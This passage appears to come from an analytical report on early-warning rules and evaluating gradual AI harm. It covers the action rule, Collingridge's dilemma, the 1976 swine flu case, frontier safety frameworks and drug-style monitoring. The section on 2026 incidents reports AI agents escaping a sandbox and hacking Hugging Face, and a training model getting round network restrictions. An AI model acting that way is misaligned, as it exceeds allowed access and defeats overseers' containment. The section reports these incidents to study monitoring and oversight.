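Suppose that each catastrophe would cost $100 million and that a measure would prevent half of that loss. After an alarm, *p* is 14%, so the measure saves about $7 million on average. If it costs $1 million, it is well worth taking, even though the alarm is probably false. Responding to all 114 alarms would cost $114 million and save $800 million in the 16 real cases. If the measure cost $10 million, the same responses would cost $1.14 billion and still save only $800 million.

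To argue that people should ignore alarms because most are false, a critic must therefore also show that the response is expensive or would prevent little harm. However, the rule adds up costs and savings regardless of who bears them. It also leaves out the harm that follows if people stop responding after many false alarms, which may happen but is hard to estimate.

Its recommendations are also unstable when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is the whole future of humanity, almost any probability of losing it justifies almost any expense, and the decision depends on a figure that nobody can check. The response may also have a small probability of causing an equally large loss.

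### Collingridge's dilemma

As a harmful process advances, its endpoint usually becomes more likely and harder to prevent. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a version of this problem in a 1980 book, and Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can change a technology early on, but they know too little about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

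A benefits office could cancel its contract for an AI system in the first month, before it has any evidence of harm. By the time it has plenty of evidence, perhaps ten years later, it may have no staff left who can decide claims without the system.

Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to look for technologies that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be mistakes, rather than to rely on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling describe how he preferred to keep several options available, keep fixed costs low and use many small units instead of a few very large ones. He treated long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of inflexibility, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. The drawback of using small units is the loss of economies of scale.

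He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortage build extra capacity, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and their growing demand seems to confirm the forecast. Similarly, a benefits office that expects full automation might stop training caseworkers, and the resulting shortage would make automation look unavoidable.

Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions against more powerful interests. This gap matters for gradual harm because a technically open option is of little use to people who have no say in whether anyone takes it.

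### Acting at once or waiting

The ten-stage chain, with its 0.7 chance of advancing at each stage, illustrates the dilemma numerically. Suppose reaching the endpoint causes a loss of 100 and acting causes a loss of 5. Acting at stage 1 prevents 90% of the endpoint loss, but acting at stage 6 prevents 60% and acting at stage 9 only 10%.

| Stage at which people act | Chance of reaching the endpoint | Share of loss preventable | Expected saving | Net benefit |
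|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.9 | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| 6 | 24% | 0.6 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 70% | 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Acting in the middle has the largest net benefit, but the figure of 9.4 applies only once the process has reached stage 6. At stage 1, the process has a 17% chance of getting that far, so a plan to wait and act at stage 6 has an expected net benefit of about 1.6. This is still better than acting at once, because waiting avoids intervening in the 83% of cases where the process stops by itself.

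Changing the preventable shares alone would not reverse this result. Even if acting at stage 1 prevented the entire loss, it would save only 4.0 on average, less than its cost of 5. Acting at once would be better only if the loss were larger or early action cost less.

| Assumptions | Act at stage 1 | Wait and act at stage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Loss of 300 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
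| Loss of 300, and only 30% preventable at stage 6 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Loss of 100, but acting at stage 1 costs only 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

With a loss of 300, waiting is slightly better if people can still prevent 60% of it at stage 6, and much worse if they can prevent only 30%. Collingridge's argument gives some reason to expect the case in the last row, since he thought control became more expensive over time.

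All these figures assume that someone will notice stage 6 and act promptly. In the second row, waiting is better only if the chance of that happening is above about 92%, which is a lot to expect of an institution that has already let five stages pass. The calculation also includes only the harm at the endpoint. If the process hurts people at stages 2 to 5, early action prevents some of that harm too.

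### Swine flu in 1976

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case studies on how governments responded to early warnings. The first, in 2001, covered only hazards that governments had acted on too late. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which looks for cases where governments acted on warnings that turned out to be false.

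In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains typically spread at a low level late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population of about 200 million and asked Congress for $135 million.

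By mid-December, the Center for Disease Control had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the Center suspended the programme after about 40 million vaccinations. The epidemic never came. The government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation, on top of its direct spending.

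The original decision looks less foolish when judged by the action rule than by its outcome. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, a budget of $135 million was justified at any probability of such a pandemic above about 7%, leaving aside the deaths vaccination might prevent or cause. Hansen and Tickner also think mass vaccination was not obviously the wrong decision, even with hindsight.

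But one adviser suggested another option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have kept most of the protection while postponing the irreversible step of injecting millions of people. According to some accounts, the Center's director and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break in a meeting because distribution would take too long. Their concern was serious, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before large outbreaks began. Still, the minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

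Evidence that the virus was mild also appeared while the programme went ahead. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. Such results might have had more influence if officials had agreed in advance to repeat their evaluation.

### Four false alarms among 88 claims

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk was not real.

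| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence remained uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The problem was a trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The other three genuine false alarms also came from the United States. In 1971, the agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. From 1977, the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to humans. Regulators were slow to approve irradiated food after the evidence had shown it was safe for consumers.

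Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their review shows that critics often call a regulation needless without good evidence. But the 4 false alarms among its 88 cases don't give a general rate, because the cases are not a sample of all precautionary regulations. Most came from four works by critics of regulation, who chose the examples to make a point. Estimating a general rate would require a list of every precautionary measure a government adopted in a given period, and what researchers later learned about each risk.

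The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the definition. If all 32 disputed cases eventually proved harmless, it would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Hansen and Tickner classed another 32 cases as either a real risk or a false alarm, and one in eight of those was a false alarm. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

Some harmful alarms fall outside Hansen and Tickner's definition of a regulatory false alarm. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Later studies and reviews found no good evidence for the link. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But the drop in vaccinations is still the kind of harm to consider when deciding whether to publish a warning.

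### Precautions carry risks too

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should not wait for proof of harm before acting against it. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

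In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle, arguing that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulating an activity can create risks, and so can leaving it alone. A principle that forbids every risky step therefore forbids both. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed benefits, assume that nature is safe, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and ignore probabilities and the side effects of regulation.

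Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend a great deal to prevent an unlikely disaster, as governments do against terrorism. His argument would support the action rule as long as the evaluator also counts the harm that a precaution might cause. For example, if a measure to prevent a loss of 100 has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 200, the evaluator would count an expected loss of 2 against it.

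In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) replies that Sunstein attacks an exaggerated version of the principle. Sachs defines the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulating activities that pose serious threats, which an activity's proponent can overturn with evidence. Regulators may still weigh costs and benefits, but the proponent has to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. American drug licensing already works this way, and it has not paralysed medicine. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* does not limit the strong version to serious or irreversible threats, so the two sides are partly disagreeing about different principles.

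The reply answers the charge of paralysis, since a presumption that evidence can overturn does not forbid everything. The presumption also gives companies a reason to study their products before selling them, which addresses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. The reply does not settle how much evidence is enough, and a demanding standard can delay a drug that would have saved lives. Sachs concedes that the principle is unsuitable as a universal rule.

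Requiring companies to prove that their products are safe is particularly hard when harm accumulates across many products. A drug company can run a trial of its own drug, but no software company could run a trial to show that its product, combined with thousands of others, will leave workers with enough bargaining power. Requiring such proof would in practice prohibit the product, while requiring proof only that the product is harmless by itself would miss the accumulated harm.

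Hansen and Tickner's review describes a case in which regulators avoided choosing between two dangers by restricting a substance instead of banning it. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, but they can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978, the US agriculture department required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Average residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its level 20 years earlier, without any loss of protection against botulism.

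### Choosing a response that people can undo

The benefits office also has more choices than using its AI system freely or switching it off. Suppose permanently losing the ability to decide claims by hand would cost the office 100, and managers can choose one of three measures. The costs and effects here are invented.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth its cost above | Best of the three when the probability is |
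|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep extra caseworkers in practice | 2 | 50% | 4% | 4% to 40% |
| Limit the system to simple claims | 6 | 60% | 10% | 40% to 80% |
| Stop using the system | 30 | 90% | 33% | above 80% |

At a probability of 50%, stopping the system would save 45 and cost 30, so it passes the action rule. But limiting the system would save 30 and cost 6, which leaves the office better off by 24 instead of 15. A measure that passes the rule is better than doing nothing, but the evaluator still has to compare it with cheaper measures.

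Closer monitoring is not in the table because it prevents harm only by allowing better decisions. In the original timing example, a plan to wait until stage 6 was worth 1.6, but officials could follow it only if they knew when the process had reached that stage. If the alternative was to do nothing, the monitoring was therefore worth 1.6 to an official at stage 1.

Some measures are also easier to withdraw than others. If the alarm proves false, managers can stop monitoring or reassign the extra caseworkers within weeks. They can lift a limit on use almost as quickly, though the limit will have made some claimants wait longer. A halt may be harder to reverse if the supplier closes or its engineers leave, and it ends the use that might have shown whether the system was safe.

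A measure that is easy to undo is attractive when better evidence is on its way. This doesn't always favour the mildest measure. If the last experienced caseworkers are about to retire, temporarily halting automated decision-making may be the only way to keep the option of returning to human decisions.

### Prevention, response and resilience

What people can still do also depends on how far the damage has spread. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. If *c*, *g* and *e* are the probabilities that a danger gets past each layer, given that it has got past the earlier ones, the probability of extinction is

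*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the risk is 1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk, but lowering *g* by 0.05 reduces it only to 0.9%, whereas lowering *e* by 0.05 reduces it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing proportional reductions. They also recommend dividing a large budget among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer eventually run out.

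Once a catastrophe has started, an evaluator can drop *c* from the formula, and the risk in the example rises from 1% to 5%. Spending on prevention can no longer reduce the risk from that catastrophe, but halving *g* or *e* would still halve it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a danger cascading if it grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Such dangers usually give people more chances to respond, and an early response may achieve much more than a late one. The researchers recommend detecting damage early, keeping a response ready and making sure the process cannot disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer. Likewise, a benefits office should not depend on its AI system to train the caseworkers who would replace the system.

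Some conditions weaken several layers at once. If public distrust increased each of the three probabilities by half, the risk in the example would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions could raise the risk in this way even if none of them could cause a catastrophe alone.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues address extinction and leave other permanent losses aside, but the layers of their framework can be adapted to the benefits office. Prevention means keeping enough caseworkers in practice. Response means training more of them as soon as the yearly test shows a decline. Resilience might mean paying every claimant a provisional amount while the system is down.

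The layers are harder to separate in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the harm is the loss of things people would use to respond to it, such as strikes, votes and officials who can refuse orders. Each step would then reduce how much of the remaining loss people could prevent, so waiting for clearer evidence would be worth less than it would be against a danger that left those means intact.

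## How do early-warning rules in technology governance deal with gradual harm?

People who decide case by case whether a finding is serious enough can keep putting off a response, as the self-torturer can. An early-warning rule removes some of that discretion by setting a trigger in advance. The trigger is an indicator value or a kind of event that calls for a specified response, such as a report to a regulator or a halt to training. Most such rules for AI are triggered either by what a system can do or by a certain kind of incident. Drug regulators also keep measuring a product's effects for as long as people use it, but hardly anyone does this yet for AI.

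| Design | What it watches | Part of a harmful process it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Test results for one AI system | The time before any harm | Harm from many systems that each pass |
| Event trigger | Incidents that meet a definition | Anything from the first identifiable incident | Small harms with no clear beginning |
| Surveillance of effects | What happens to users over months or years | The middle, while harm builds up | Harms that nobody has thought to measure |

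### Triggers on what a system can do

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. In aviation, the regulator sets this limit, which in the US is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The company then chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. It also chooses a key control indicator, which measures how well its safeguards work. It sets a threshold for each indicator and links the two with an "if-then" rule. If the model's score reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second.

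Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance a year that its model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. It estimates that a model that solves 40% of the hacking tasks in a test would create a 5% chance without safeguards, so the safeguards must prevent at least 80% of these attacks. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, the estimate is 20%, and the safeguards must prevent 95%. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the score and the strength of the safeguards also fixes the third. The weak point is the estimate that links test scores to attacks, which Campos and colleagues would base partly on surveys of experts.

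Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from this scheme. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Measurable thresholds were rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk indicators, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeeding. Nine scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release, when a gradual harm would appear.

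Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct. They also did the work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the scheme by Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly measures how far a framework falls short of SaferAI's own ideal. But anyone can check whether a framework contains numbers. If it doesn't, outsiders cannot tell when a company has crossed its threshold, and the company can decide afterwards what the threshold meant.

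### What companies promise to do at the threshold

No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic was one of four that scored 50%, because its policy at the time committed it to pause training more capable models. Version 3.0 of that policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

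OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's earlier one contain clauses that compare risk with that of competitors.

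Such a clause moves the baseline, as the regulator does by comparing each survey of a wetland with a recent one. Suppose every company's rule allows 5% more risk than the riskiest product on the market, and each company uses the full allowance. After ten such increases, the riskiest product carries 63% more risk than the first one did, although every company has followed its rule.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union that described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first set out in 2023. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules just as they were coming into use. It announced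 tougher safeguards, so the revision may well be an improvement. Outsiders can judge this only if a company explains each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions, across several companies, seemed to weaken commitments without a clear justification.

These frameworks have some legal force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. However, a framework that makes few definite commitments is hard to violate.

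### Why capability thresholds overlook slow harm

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it could lead to a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three capabilities currently qualify: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A permanent loss of human influence could meet the last criterion because it would be irremediable. It is less likely to count as severe, because OpenAI reserves that word for harms that kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also be hard to measure, because tests of a single model cannot show how far a society has come to depend on AI as a whole.

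*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) raised two concerns about the first version of Anthropic's policy: several models that are each below a danger threshold might exceed it together, and widespread automation might lead to a catastrophe that no single system could cause. For example, if ten products each took over 5% of a benefits office's decisions, the office would have handed over half of them, but no supplier would have a reason for alarm.

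An institution could use the same "if-then" pairs for a slow harm. For the benefits office that is losing its experienced caseworkers, the risk indicator could be the number who remain, and the control indicator the number of people who start training each year. If only 32 caseworkers remain, training has to begin, and eight people must start each year to replace those who leave. This threshold applies to the institution that depends on AI, so no test by the developer could replace it.

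### Triggers on events

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-part procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and ran ten incidents through it. For each one, they asked whether the procedure would have raised the alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the answer would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to a milder alert, and the procedure discarded the other three.

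The procedure worked well for sudden, severe incidents, such as a spying campaign in which a state-sponsored group used an Anthropic coding tool. Harms that built up from many small cases were harder to handle. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might score only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, and escalation normally required a 4. The procedure caught the problem because one of its steps groups incidents that share a cause.

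Gomez and colleagues report that neither these images nor the psychological harm linked to chatbots reached level 4 in any single category of harm, though both reached level 3 in several. The scale has no rule for adding categories together, so the escalation seems to have depended on how the assessors judged the combined harm, and other assessors might have judged it differently.

In one of the discarded incidents, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The procedure discarded the case because AI had not caused the shooting. A rule that counts only harms caused by AI can therefore leave out an AI company's failure to act on warning signs.

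### Laws that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues found that the AI Act and SB 53, as they stood in April 2026, mostly require companies to report an incident only after harm has occurred. All four categories of "serious incident" in the AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. One provision of SB 53 applies without confirmed harm when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

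Neither law provides a way to add up related incidents. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, applies to a single incident. By contrast, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU regulation for the financial sector, requires firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10,000 wrongly refused benefit claims, and 30 offices each wrongly refuse 400 after the same software update. If each office is judged separately, none has to report anything, even though the total of 12,000 exceeds the threshold.

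The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The International Health Regulations, which govern how states report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, set a much earlier trigger for some diseases. A state must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, because even one case is so informative. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a confirmed case is almost never a false alarm, and an outbreak can grow quickly. A single wrongful refusal of benefits is much less informative, because every office makes some mistakes, with or without AI.

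Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that together justify escalation before any harm has occurred:

1. There is only a short time in which to intervene.
2. Without action, severe and irreversible harm is very likely.
3. No single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the harm that results.

The theft of a dangerous model may meet all three conditions. The developer knows about the theft, but the harm happens somewhere else, possibly within days. The slow loss of skills in a benefits office meets only the third condition for most of its course, because there are years in which to act and the endpoint is unlikely at first. By the time it meets the first two, few of the skills may be left.

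These conditions are reasonable for an international emergency but would be too strict for ordinary reporting. Under the rule that weighs the preventable loss against the burden of a response, a report can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm than a halt, because it is a much smaller burden. Regulators could ask for reports early and keep the three conditions for drastic measures. They would probably have to make the reports compulsory, because developers usually see the hazard first and have the least incentive to reveal it.

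### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report and coverage by Fortune date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. There had been many earlier signs. The research organisation METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

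Anthropic was also late to recognise similar incidents. Free Press Journal notes that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April. Even when a rule requires companies to report incidents, they cannot do so until they notice them.

OpenAI acted faster on what it found later in the year.

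| 2026 | What OpenAI found | Kind of trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Event | Recognised a week after the attack, followed by new containment and monitoring |
| August | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a new model, Astra | Capability | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security standards |
| September | A model in training had reached the internet | Event | Alert within 15 minutes, then an 11-day halt |
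| September to November | A later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, needed more time to meet safety standards | Review before release | Held back |

The August finding is the clearest case of a capability trigger that led to action before any harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the day after the company reached it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, a narrower step than the general halt in the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Later that month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its post *Path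 to Astra*, and AFP reported that the release to selected customers began two days later.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get round its network restrictions. It gained only limited access to the internet, so a law triggered only by death, injury or major damage would probably not have required a response. OpenAI nevertheless stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The July attack had made this event easier to take seriously. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the attack had shown OpenAI that its earlier safety assumptions were not strong enough.

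OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That lead time would have been useful, but OpenAI built the system after the attack and tested it on one it already understood. The replay does not show how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack or how many false alarms it raises in an ordinary week.

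OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that every model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The reviews are timed to the product's development rather than to the progress of any gradual harm to its users. Each new model starts again at the first review, so a company could properly pass every review while its customers became steadily more dependent on its products.

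One of the new measures does concern what people can still reverse. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. An evaluator could track this time from year to year, as the benefits office does with its annual shutdown. But the measure covers only OpenAI's own research, and knowing how quickly OpenAI could switch off a model would not help a hospital that could not work without it.

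### Harms with no starting date

Event triggers are designed for harms that happen on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is the roughly 500,000 people a week whose conversations with ChatGPT show signs of serious mental distress. Counting this as an international incident would set off a constant alarm that people would learn to ignore, but not counting it would leave one of the largest harms in the study outside the rules.

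One proposal is to borrow a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI currently publishes figures on mental distress and Anthropic on disempowerment, and nobody can add the two together. They would then have to measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Both steps would have to come before anyone could set tolerances, such as a limit on how far a rate may rise above its baseline.

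This would be a clear improvement, but the choice of baseline could hide much of the harm. Gomez and colleagues want the alarm to respond to an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. If 500,000 distressed users a week becomes the baseline, the same number next year will look normal. A slow enough rise might never look abnormal either, as with the shrinking wetland. Their proposal also allows for alarms when a rate crosses a fixed threshold or keeps rising over a set period, and these matter most for gradual harm.

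### How drug regulators look for slow harms

Drug regulators expect to miss some harms before approval. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. Once two million people take the drug, there will be about 200 cases. Some effects also appear only after years of use, and a one-year trial would miss these no matter how many patients it had.

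Doctors and patients report suspected side effects after a drug is approved, and analysts look for reactions that appear unusually often. Suppose 4% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio of 4 is a signal that needs investigation. Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people take the drug, and it stays the same if publicity doubles every kind of report about the drug. Publicity about liver failure in particular would raise the ratio, so a high ratio does not prove that the drug causes liver failure. Investigators next compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, usually using medical records. If the drug does seem to cause the harm, the regulator can add a warning, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

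Individual reports work best for detecting a striking illness that appears soon after a dose. A patient whose memory declines over ten years will rarely suspect a drug. For slow harms, researchers depend much more on records of the same people over many years, with a comparison group that did not take the drug.

### Watching for dependency and lost skills

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose adapting this kind of monitoring to AI, particularly to look for dependency, loss of skills and the replacement of human company. They argue that companies test their systems as if every user were a healthy adult. A child may not understand what a chatbot is, a teenager may find it harder to stop using one, and a trainee may never acquire a skill that an experienced colleague already has.

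Independent bodies would monitor the systems in three layers. Simulated users of different ages would constantly test them. Experts, including child psychologists and specialists in ageing, would investigate whatever looked suspicious. A third group would track real use over time, with a separate baseline for each age group. Indicators could include how long people take to end a session, how their contact with AI compares with their contact with other people, how often they challenge wrong answers, and how well they perform a task without AI.

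A single average could hide the harm. Suppose 90% of users are adults whose sessions shorten from 30 minutes to 28, while the other 10% are teenagers whose sessions lengthen from 40 minutes to 60. The average for all users rises only from 31 minutes to 31.2.

Williams and Scurrell acknowledge several difficulties. Monitors would struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of schools, families and the economy. Older and younger users also grew up with different technology, so a difference between them may not be due to age. The idea that AI prevents learners from acquiring skills is still a hypothesis, since most research on relying on machines for mental work has studied adults. Existing practice is also poor, with only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration having a plan for monitoring after release.

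Their rule for raising the alarm does not fit gradual harm very well. It prioritizes severe incidents involving vulnerable people, so one such incident can lead to action when many milder ones would not. Elsewhere they recommend adding up mild signals to detect harm that accumulates. A monitoring body would need both rules, with separate thresholds, or the severe incidents would take up all its attention.

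The comparison with drugs also has limits. Prescriptions record who took a drug and when, and the drug stays the same for years. AI models change every few months, and there may soon be few non-users left to serve as a comparison group. The slow loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to detect this way, because it has no symptoms in any one person. Monitoring individual users could reveal that people are forgetting how to do their jobs, but showing that employers no longer need them would require economic data.

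### When a warning and an evaluation disagree

An early warning indicates whether some future event is near. An intermediate evaluation uses this information to help estimate prospective harm, but it also includes the harm already done and the options people have already lost.

Suppose a benefits office wants early warning of a breakdown that would stop all payments.

| | First year | Third year |
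|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakdown within a year | 5% | 5% |
| People wrongly refused so far | 500 | 2,500 |
| Caseworkers who can decide claims by hand | 40 | 24 |

The warning has not changed, and an official responsible only for preventing breakdowns could truthfully report that all is well. An evaluator would find the situation much worse, because five times as many people have suffered and a breakdown, though no more likely, would now be harder to survive.

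The two can also differ in the other direction. In August 2026, OpenAI had a serious warning about Astra's abilities but had reported no harm from that model. An evaluation then would have recorded high prospective harm, little or no realised harm, and a good chance of containing it because the model was still inside the company.

Officials can cancel a warning once the danger has passed, as happened after the swine flu scare of 1976. But the evaluation of gradual harm has to continue, because the people harmed in the meantime may need compensation and the office may still need to rebuild the skills it has lost.

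### Separate regulators or a shared view

Kasirzadeh argues that dividing AI risks among separate frameworks means harm can build up unnoticed, which she calls the risk fragmentation problem. She describes a split between social and existential risks, and points out that people who assess immediate harms seldom connect their work to long-term effects. She proposes combining a network of sector monitors with central oversight of the most advanced systems.

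Three regulators, supervising independent news, fair courts and honest election counts, might each accept a 15% decline in their own field. If a democracy needs all three, and its strength is the product of the fractions that remain, it has lost 39% of its strength without any regulator finding a breach. If the losses don't combine this way, separate regulators will miss much less.

One problem with broad monitoring is that if seven agencies watch the same indicators, each can assume that another will act. A specialised regulator may have a narrow view, but everyone knows whom to blame when it fails. Campos and colleagues recommend naming a risk owner, a person responsible for managing a particular risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that only Microsoft's framework clearly did so. A shared system could also make responsibility clear if each indicator had one owner and one body had a duty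 to respond when several indicators worsened together.

People can also manipulate whatever the monitors measure. Kasirzadeh warns that a company might argue for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its system falls into a lower risk class. Williams and Scurrell warn that audits can turn into rituals that produce certificates without making anyone safer. If a regulator judged benefits offices by how often caseworkers overrule the AI system, managers could tell them to overrule it at random. It is harder to manipulate a test of whether caseworkers catch wrongful refusals planted among the system's decisions, provided nobody in the office knows which ones are planted.

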